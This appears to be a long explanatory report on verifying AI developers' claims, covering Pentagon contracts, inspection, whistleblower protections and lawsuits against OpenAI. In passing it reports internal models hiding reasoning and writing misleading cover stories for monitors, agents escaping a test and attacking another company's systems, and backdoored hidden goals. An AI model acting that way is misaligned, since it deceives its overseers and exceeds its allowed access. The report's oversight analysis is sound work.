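OpenAI said it had secured the same two limits, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that observers suspected OpenAI's safeguards were weaker, because Hegseth had just refused to concede these points to Anthropic.

The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gave the public some grounds for suspicion. The contract allowed the model to be used for "all lawful purposes". It barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy required human control. It also prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information.

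A great deal of surveillance may be lawful. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that US authorities can legally buy personal data from brokers. If they had AI analyze enough of it, this could amount to mass surveillance and still be legal.

Within days, after widespread criticism (The Intercept, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, negotiated two more clauses. They prohibit anyone from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses commercially bought data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on March 3 that the parties had agreed on the wording but had not formally signed it.

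The new clauses were an improvement because they directly addressed Jain's example. However, they prohibit only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Anthropic had worried that an AI system might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and these words might not cover that. OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service, but neither published clause contains that promise.

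Readers also could not confirm OpenAI's claim that later changes in law or policy would not loosen the contract's limits. OpenAI wrote that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at the time. The excerpts give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but elsewhere they refer to "applicable" law and directives, which could be read to include future ones. A lawyer with the full contract might settle this quickly.

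Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original wording had left legitimate questions unanswered. In remarks quoted by TechRadar, he added that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

### Secrecy about the contract

The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. OpenAI's February 27 amendment has a section called "System Oversight" that might explain who checks the limits, but the government redacted all of it.

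One unredacted clause caused a further dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that it described special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", although OpenAI had told the public that it was not giving the Pentagon models with their guardrails off. The company said the clause came from a draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the final contract did not include it.

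The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to a version of the contract with the same number. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. The lawyer later said it was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. The Intercept still did not have it when it published the story on September 8. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a neutral party.)

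OpenAI may well be telling the truth, since government offices sometimes release the wrong file. But the clause would embarrass both the company and the Pentagon, so their two denials are little more convincing than one. The final text could settle the question, but the corresponding passage in the February 27 version is completely redacted.

The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality to justify its redactions. These are good reasons for hiding some things. An enemy could exploit knowledge of which requests the filters block or which missions use the model. A sentence that prohibits spying on Americans seems much harder to exploit, and OpenAI has already published several.

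Congress has not been much better informed than the public. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified systems. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the contractual guardrails.

### The Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic

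The Pentagon had its own reasons to doubt Anthropic's intentions. In the memorandum that justified the designation, Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation.

Anthropic answered with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. To change the model's behavior, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government then backed away from the claim about remote access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, because the company might secretly train its moral views into a model before it is installed.

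The public worries that a developer may have trained hidden goals into its model. Testing cannot rule this out, because a determined developer could make the behavior appear only in response to a rare trigger. But that is equally true of the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic differed from them by disagreeing openly, which seems to be poor evidence of secret sabotage.

On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and set the designation aside. But Hegseth had also excluded the company under a second, broader law, and on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld that exclusion two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good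 intentions, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the majority considered that enough to create a risk.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant to apply to a contractor that honestly and openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being labeled a threat. If she is right about the effect, the ruling will make stated limits less believable, because a developer would have a reason to announce firm limits to the public and accept vague ones in a secret contract.

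On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still listed as ongoing in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In September, the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

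### What an inspector could check

The easiest check would be to publish every clause that limits use or creates an exception. Readers would then know what the parties had promised, but not whether they had kept their promises.

An inspector with a security clearance could next examine the system the military actually runs. Signed hardware records could help show which model and filters it had loaded, and the inspector could try requests that the contract forbids. OpenAI says that it runs the filters itself, provides the model only through the cloud, and keeps its own cleared staff involved. It claims this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If so, OpenAI can see much more than Anthropic could. But OpenAI is independent only of the Pentagon, and people who suspect bad faith distrust OpenAI too.

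Filters also have trouble detecting surveillance. A request to match two lists of names looks much the same whether the lists contain foreign agents or American protesters. The inspector would therefore need the logs and enough information about each project to know where its data came from.

Some of the necessary records already existed for Claude Gov, because its safeguard gave every prompt a risk score. Reading prompts at random would seldom turn up a rare violation, so the inspector could start with the highest-scoring prompts, then read a smaller random sample to look for violations the scoring missed.

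The inspector could report to Congress each year on how many requests the filters had blocked, how many exceptions the company and its customer had agreed on, and how many violations the inspector had found in the logs. An enemy would learn little from most of these totals. The public would still have to take somebody's word for them, but if cleared members from both political parties could read the full report, at least some would have a political reason to object to a misleading summary. This would be more reassuring than a statement from the company and its customer alone. Without such a system, a violation would probably become known only if an employee disclosed it.

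### What enforcement reports count

Most of what outsiders know about how developers monitor ordinary customers and cut them off comes from the developers' own reports on misuse. The reports don't use a common measure. OpenAI said in its October 2025 threat report that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. Anthropic's August 2025 report focused on individual cases, including a criminal who used Claude to extort at least 17 organizations. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges.

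Ranking the companies by these numbers would be a mistake, because one network might consist of a few accounts or thousands. Outsiders also can't recompute the totals, because each developer holds the conversations, wrote the rules for detecting misuse, and chose which cases to publish.

The most important missing number is how much misuse the developer failed to notice. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 accounts for fraud. If it catches half of all fraudulent accounts, another 1,000 are still active, but if it catches 5%, another 19,000 are. The developer's report would look the same in both cases. A rise in bans could reflect more misuse, better detection or a stricter policy.

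Detailed cases are somewhat easier to check, because a victim, the police or another technology company may be able to confirm them. They show that the developer sometimes enforces its policy. To estimate how often, an auditor could examine random samples of banned and active accounts and count the mistakes in each, although this would mean reading private conversations. Even a perfect report would omit customers whose conversations the developer can't see, such as those using Claude Gov.

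### Claims that a model is being withheld

When a developer says it has withheld a model, outsiders can confirm little except that they don't have access themselves, and they can't see who else does. Anthropic never released Claude Mythos Preview to the public, but it openly gave access to selected partners and later to parts of the government. The California court cites news reports from around April that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. At the time, the government was defending its claim that Anthropic was a security risk.

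For a model with restricted access, the developer could publish the names of all the organizations that have it, or give the list to an auditor if some names are secret. Each organization could confirm its own entry. If an unlisted organization turned out to be using the model, that would show that the developer's claim about who has access was false.

A claim that only the developer's staff use a model is harder to check, because there are no outside customers to ask. An auditor would need the access logs, as well as compute records to show that the logs were complete. The developer would also have to define "internal use". Otherwise it could truthfully say that it had never released a model, even if it used that model to write the training data for one it sells.

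## Whistleblowers and their legal protection

If a company breaks its own limits where outsiders can't look, an employee probably knows. Employees can also describe things that chips and tests don't record, such as what a manager said, what the team knew when it published a claim, and what the team was trying to achieve.

If testers find that a chatbot recommends its maker's products too often, the person who wrote the graders' instructions could say whether a manager had asked for the bias, and might still have an email showing this.

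Insiders can give the most direct evidence that outsiders are likely to get about a developer's motives. But many insiders see only their own project, and two people who sat through the same meeting may remember different reasons for the decision.

### What happens to a report

Employees can report a concern inside the company, to a regulator, to a legislator or to the press, but only the press has the job of informing the public.

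An internal report is the easiest to make. *SB 53* (2025), California's law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to let certain employees report serious dangers anonymously. The company must send the employee monthly updates and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. An internal report may get a problem fixed, but the public learns of it only if the company discloses it.

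A regulator doesn't work for the company, but it may keep a report just as private. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, runs an online inbox for whistleblowers. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, whistleblowers should hear what the office has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. But Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" with the company, so a well-founded report could end in a private correction.

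California exempts employees' reports from its public records law. The state's attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor or other agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 the attorney general will also publish a yearly summary of the reports, anonymized and aggregated, so Californians may learn how many employees came forward but not which companies they worked for.

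A member of Congress can raise a report in a public hearing if a staff member finds it credible and a committee wants to hold the hearing. A journalist needs enough evidence to satisfy an editor and usually a lawyer, and will normally ask the company for a reply. Going to a journalist is the most direct route to the public, but it gives the employee the least legal protection. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, but doesn't list journalists.

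People who suspect that auditors have been captured will also suspect anyone who can stop a whistleblower's report. For example, someone who thinks the regulator is friendly to the industry will not be reassured when it says it has received no complaints worth mentioning.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the "right to warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company, to keep equity they had already earned. The Information describes the policy as "under-the-radar". Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign. He risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI (the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies).

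After the press covered the story, OpenAI dropped the clause from future contracts and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. AIWI reports that Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that the company's confidentiality agreements broke federal law. The SEC has not announced any action.

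In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws wouldn't help, because those laws focus on illegal activity and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated" (quoted by the Institute for Law & AI).

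The exit terms are a good example of what outsiders miss, since no audit of a model would have found them. They also gave the people best placed to contradict OpenAI's public statements a large financial reason not to, so it was a mistake to take former employees' silence before May 2024 as reassuring.

### What the law protects

By December 2026, California and the EU had laws protecting some AI whistleblowers. The main US federal proposal was still a bill when its supporters reviewed it that summer.

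| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | People professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose AI models | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, or a substantial danger that the company failed to address appropriately |
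| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate | The AI Office, anonymously if they wish | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists to report it. Employees can also report breaches of the act itself, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids certain false statements about risk. Covered employees are therefore protected when they report a developer for breaking a safety pledge in its framework.

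Employees who qualify get strong protection. If a dismissed employee shows that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Courts can also order temporary relief while a case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence.

Few employees qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections, however. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The engineers who train a model and the staff who write instructions for graders may well fall outside the definition, even though they would be among the first to know about a hidden goal. "Illusion" is a little strong, because an older California law still protects employees in general when they report violations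 of law. But employees who don't qualify under SB 53 lack its protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

A developer can also deceive the public without creating a catastrophic risk. Suppose it says its model is even-handed but secretly trains it to favor the company's products. SB 53 would not protect an employee who reported this, because nobody's life is at stake and the lie isn't about catastrophic risk. Before speaking, the employee would have to work out an argument that the lie broke some other law, perhaps one on consumer protection. If no law forbids the lie, the employee probably has no legal protection.

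Military use is another gap. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It would therefore do little to protect an employee who saw the Pentagon lawfully cross one of the developer's red lines.

The EU lets more people report. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to anyone "professionally connected" to a provider, which seems to include outside evaluators and suppliers. Whistleblowers can write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Until August 2, 2026, confidentiality was their main safeguard. The Commission had announced that from that date, the EU Whistleblower Directive, which protects people from retaliation, would cover reports of AI Act breaches. The AI Office began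 enforcing the act on the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But a report still has to concern a breach of the law, so lawful deception isn't covered here either.

U.S. senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, and it went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions (U.S. Senate, 2025). In June 2026, two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

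The bill's main advantage is that it protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" even when nobody has broken a law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. The federal law with the same standard covers only government employees, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct.

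Mark Gitau and three of the same people went through the bill clause by clause in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). They want it passed but found several weaknesses. The most awkward is a phrase that protects a report of danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond". The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a company could point to almost anything it did and argue that the employee had no protection.

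They also point out that the bill doesn't cover people who work for outside evaluators. If a METR researcher discovered that a developer had published only its favorable test results, the bill would probably not protect them, because they work for METR rather than the developer. The developer could also end METR's access. Narrow definitions caused similar trouble under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many of them because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the company itself. Congress later amended the law.

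The bill offers reinstatement and double back pay, but Sayidali and colleagues say it isn't clear that a court would treat the loss of equity as retaliation. They suggest adding a sentence to the bill saying that it is. They would also make it illegal for a company to impose a silencing agreement, as an SEC rule already does in finance. The bill only prevents a company from enforcing such an agreement against someone who has already spoken, and many employees won't know that their agreement is unenforceable.

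The bill could even leave whistleblowers worse off, depending on what Congress passes with it. A rival House draft, the Great American AI Act, combines whistleblower protections with a three-year limit on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Transparency International U.S. (2025) had already objected to any such trade. If federal law overrides a state's rules, breaking those rules is no longer a violation, so employees have fewer violations to report.

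### What companies promise their own staff

A few developers have published whistleblower policies that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's covers AI safety concerns as well as misconduct, and forbids retaliation. Employees can use an anonymous reporting line at any hour, and OpenAI tells them they may go to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general. After OpenAI expanded the policy in January 2026, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies, though AIWI had advised OpenAI on the changes.

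When the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reviewed the industry in November 2025, Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy, though it told the institute about its protections and planned to share more. It has since published a policy. AIWI welcomed this but could not tell how far the policy covered research partners and the extended workforce. This coverage matters now that outside evaluators work in Anthropic's offices. Four of the six major companies that AIWI tracks had still not published a policy.

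The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) also scored eight companies on the content of their policies. Three got full marks for protecting employees who responsibly go to the media after other channels have failed, and the other five got zero. The scores split the same way on stating that confidentiality agreements can't block safety reports. None of the eight got any credit for monitoring for retaliation for a year after an investigation ends, which is a weakness because a manager can easily wait a few months before retaliating.

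A good policy can still send reports to people with a conflict of interest. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written before Anthropic published its policy, noted that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint. Outsiders also can't tell how well any of these channels work. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal by AIWI, found that no major AI company published figures on outcomes, although firms in other industries often do. Publishing a yearly count of reports, investigations and confirmed problems would cost almost nothing and reveal no trade secrets.

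### How often insiders expose fraud

It is too early to say how often employees of AI developers expose false claims. Corporate fraud is the best comparison. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each.

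In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties for exposing the fraud. Financial rewards seem to have led more employees to come forward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where a federal law often gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

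Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* calculates that whistleblowers' tips led to nearly $53 billion of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, or around 70% of the total. The firm represents whistleblowers, and a few very large settlements may account for much of that money. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* acknowledges that the AI bill offers no rewards, although an AI employee might get one by reporting a breach of securities law.

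These studies cover only the frauds that came to light. In later work, Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how many stay hidden. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. The results suggested that in normal times only about a third of frauds are discovered. A lie about a model's training goals might stay hidden more often, because accounting fraud usually leaves a shortfall that somebody eventually notices.

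### What silence is worth

People who trust a developer sometimes argue that a large lie would have leaked by now. This can be tested with a little arithmetic. If *n* people know about a lie and each speaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one speaks is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table also shows how silence should change the belief of someone who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer is honest. It assumes that nobody at an honest company makes a false accusation.

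| People who know | Chance that each speaks | Chance that someone speaks | Belief in honesty after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 9.6% | 22% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% | 41% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 63% | 40% |

Silence can be quite good evidence or almost worthless, depending on how many people know (*n*) and how likely each is to speak (*p*). Outsiders don't know either number, though they can sometimes make a reasonable guess at *n*. A secret training run on the scale of Llama 3, with its 529 listed contributors, would be hard to keep quiet. If all of them knew, there would be a 65% chance that someone spoke even at *p* = 0.2%. But a hidden goal might need only a few thousand examples and a short extra run, which five people could manage. At the same *p*, the chance that at least one of the five speaks is 1%.

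Companies can also lower *n* by keeping teams apart. They have good security reasons to do this, but it also means that fewer people can connect one team's odd data with another team's public claim. The engineer who runs a job may not know that the company has promised not to run it.

The formula's weakest assumption is that people decide independently. Employees of one company share the same contracts, lawyers and share price, so what silences one tends to silence the rest. Suppose that at half of companies the terms are so harsh that nobody speaks up, and at the other half each person has a 4% chance of speaking up. The average chance per person is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 50 employees speaks up falls from 64% to about 44%.

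Equity is probably the strongest shared incentive. It is a large part of pay at many AI labs, and employees of a private company can often sell it only when the company organizes a sale. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this gives the company more of a hold over staff than an ordinary salary does. Going public, as Anthropic has done, may weaken that hold, since staff will eventually be able to sell on the market. But a scandal would still reduce the value of their shares and their friends' shares. Employees on work visas have even more to lose, and Gitau and colleagues note that the US bill doesn't forbid retaliation that targets a person's immigration status.

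An employee may also speak without the public hearing. Suppose each of 50 employees has a 2% chance of speaking. If only one in five of those who speak reaches the public, the chance that the public hears from any of them drops from 64% to 18%. More internal lines and confidential inboxes could make employees more likely to speak without making the absence of public reports any more informative, because the extra reports would go to people who keep them private.

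The absence of whistleblowers is stronger evidence against a vast conspiracy than against a quiet change by a few senior people. It also becomes stronger over time, as employees leave, sell their shares and fall out with their old bosses. A claim that no former employee has disputed in five years therefore deserves more trust than one made last month.

### How far to believe an insider

A document from a whistleblower is generally better evidence than the whistleblower's memory, because many people can examine it and it predates the dispute. Even a genuine document can mislead. For example, OpenAI says the Pentagon contract that The Intercept obtained was a draft, and outsiders could not tell whether it was.

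If a developer had published cryptographic hashes of its training files during the run, anyone could check a leaked copy against them without trusting the leaker or the newspaper. The developer could no longer call a matching file a forgery or a rejected draft, but it could still dispute what the file meant. To judge the meaning, readers would need testimony from someone who was there.

Insiders also have motives. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a familiar pattern in technology companies, in which executives support a safety team, lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and gradually cut its funding. Some of its members then go public. A company can easily portray these people as having lost an internal argument, and sometimes they have, but they can still be right about what was said in it.

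Employers may attack a critic's character too. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she considered risky. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not for her objections. Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is true, and other employees will have noticed her dismissal.

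A whistleblower's personal sacrifice is better evidence of their sincerity than the company's statements about them. Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk, which someone inventing a story for attention would rarely do. This showed that he was sincere, though not that his fears about AI were correct. Financial rewards would weaken such evidence, because doubters could say that the whistleblower acted for the money. Rewards would probably still be worth having, because schemes that pay a share of what the government recovers pay nothing for a false report.

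Anonymous sources give up much less than named ones, and readers can't examine their motives. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in Axios on November 24 that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Mills. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would choose profits over safety.

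Two dozen sources are far better than one, especially since they came from rival companies. But some of them were outside the companies, which employ thousands of people. A reporter could probably find two dozen worried employees even if most of their colleagues disagreed. "Many employees" might mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. An outsider could find out how many share the concern in a week by surveying all staff anonymously.

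On-the-record statements support part of the story. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment had written publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputed that employees were worried. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

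A critic like Zitron might answer that "too powerful to release" is what a company would like its staff to leak. That explains some of the article but not the complaints about executives, which no company would want published.

Some of the claims are easier to check than others. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An embedded evaluator could ask to see those cases and report how common they are. Employees who fear that executives will put profits first are predicting a decision, so outsiders can only compare that prediction with what the companies eventually release.

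## Courts, compelled documents and penalties for false statements

An evaluator can ask a developer for its records, and a whistleblower can leak some of them, but a court can order the developer to produce them. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and most concern a narrower question than whether a company is honest. Their main advantage is that the developer's opponent chooses the questions and the developer has to answer them.

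### How a lawsuit brings out evidence

A person or government that sues a developer must first convince a judge that the alleged conduct, if it happened, would break a law. If the case proceeds, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including emails, chat messages and private notes, in a process called discovery. Lawyers also question witnesses under oath, first in private sessions called depositions and then at the trial, if there is one. Lying under oath is a crime, and a judge can punish a company that destroys evidence.

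METR, by contrast, worked inside Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic could decline individual requests and decided what to redact. In a lawsuit, a judge settles disputes over requests and redactions, and the developer can't end the process by withdrawing access. There is also less risk that the developer will co-opt the people examining it, because an opponent who hopes to win billions of dollars has little reason to overlook a damaging email.

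However, discovery covers only evidence relevant to the legal claims. Companies can usually withhold their lawyers' confidential advice, and judges often let them keep trade secrets out of public view, so the public mostly sees what the two sides file openly or use at trial. Discovery also can't produce a document that nobody wrote. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him days later, on the condition that there be an independent investigation of his conduct. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which relies on press interviews with people close to the inquiry, the investigators never wrote a report.

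Governments can demand evidence before they sue. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face's systems. A coalition of states led by the Iowa Attorney General then asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents and not to punish employees who reported wrongdoing. In late September, California served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California sued the company in November.

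### Musk v. OpenAI

The fullest public examination of an AI developer's intentions so far is probably Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and put in $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). At its launch, OpenAI promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a for-profit company that capped investors' returns, and it later removed the caps.

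Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning to moneymaking without telling him. He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust (misused money given for a charitable purpose) and unjustly enriched themselves. According to Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI's side replied that Musk had given the money without conditions, so there was no trust for him to enforce.

Brockman had to read parts of his private diary to the jury. In 2017 he had written that the founders "cannot say we are committed to the non-profit" and that "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit". He had also asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. An auditor would have had no reason to ask for the diary, and Brockman presumably would not have volunteered it.

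Other evidence concerned Altman's honesty. Tasha McCauley, a former board member, described a "toxic culture of lying". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, answered questions in a deposition about memos he had sent the board accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person".

The diary is good evidence of what Brockman was considering in 2017, and better than a press release, because he wrote it for himself. But the line "Cannot say we are committed" could come from someone planning to break a promise or from someone unwilling to make a promise he might not keep. The diary also doesn't show what OpenAI's other leaders wanted.

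Lawyers also choose exhibits that help their side. If an honest company's staff write ten million messages and one in 100,000 looks terrible out of context, the company's opponent has 100 of these to choose from. A few bad quotations are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. A series of messages in which people make a decision, or a private message that contradicts what the company told the public that week, is much harder to explain away.

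Fortune (2026) reported that on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to reject Musk's claims. They found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, although the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult.

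The Daily Journal reports that OpenAI argued Musk had sued too late, because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk said the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its profit caps. The judge twice declined to decide before trial whether he had sued in time, because the two sides disagreed about the facts. If she had ruled for OpenAI either time, the public would never have heard the trial testimony.

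OpenAI won because Musk missed a deadline, which would have helped a dishonest company exactly as much as an honest one. Its victory should therefore not change anyone's opinion of its intentions. The jury also did not assess Musk's own conduct. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that jurors never reached OpenAI's argument that he had "unclean hands" for trying to hire its staff for a rival business.

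Two weeks after the verdict, Florida sued OpenAI and quoted the diary, the deposition and McCauley's testimony from that case in its complaint.

### The states' suits over safety claims

Consumer-protection laws, which forbid businesses to deceive customers, are a more direct way to punish false claims. A state can often win a case without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone, so a win may reveal less about the company's intentions.

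On October 14, 2026, eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed suits similar to Florida's. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states sued separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and fed users' delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Texas has sued on similar grounds, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

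The states argue that OpenAI created a façade of safety, citing examples that include its nonprofit status, the age rating of its app and a broken pledge to spend more computing power on safety research. The pledge is the easiest to check because it contained a number. Florida alleges that Altman promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on AI that might turn against humanity, but that the team got only 1% to 2%. A researcher on the team said most of the computing power it did get was on the oldest machines with the worst chips.

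Florida took these figures from a magazine article, so for now their reliability depends on the article's sources. Compute allocation records could confirm or refute them. The court would also need to determine whether the 20% referred to the hardware OpenAI had at the time or to everything it later acquired, and by when the team should have received it.

Even then, the law generally treats a broken promise as fraud only if the person making it did not intend to keep it. A court hearing such a claim would have to examine what OpenAI's leaders were planning when they made the pledge, which is what many doubters want to know. Internal messages from the weeks around the announcement might therefore be more useful than the hardware records.

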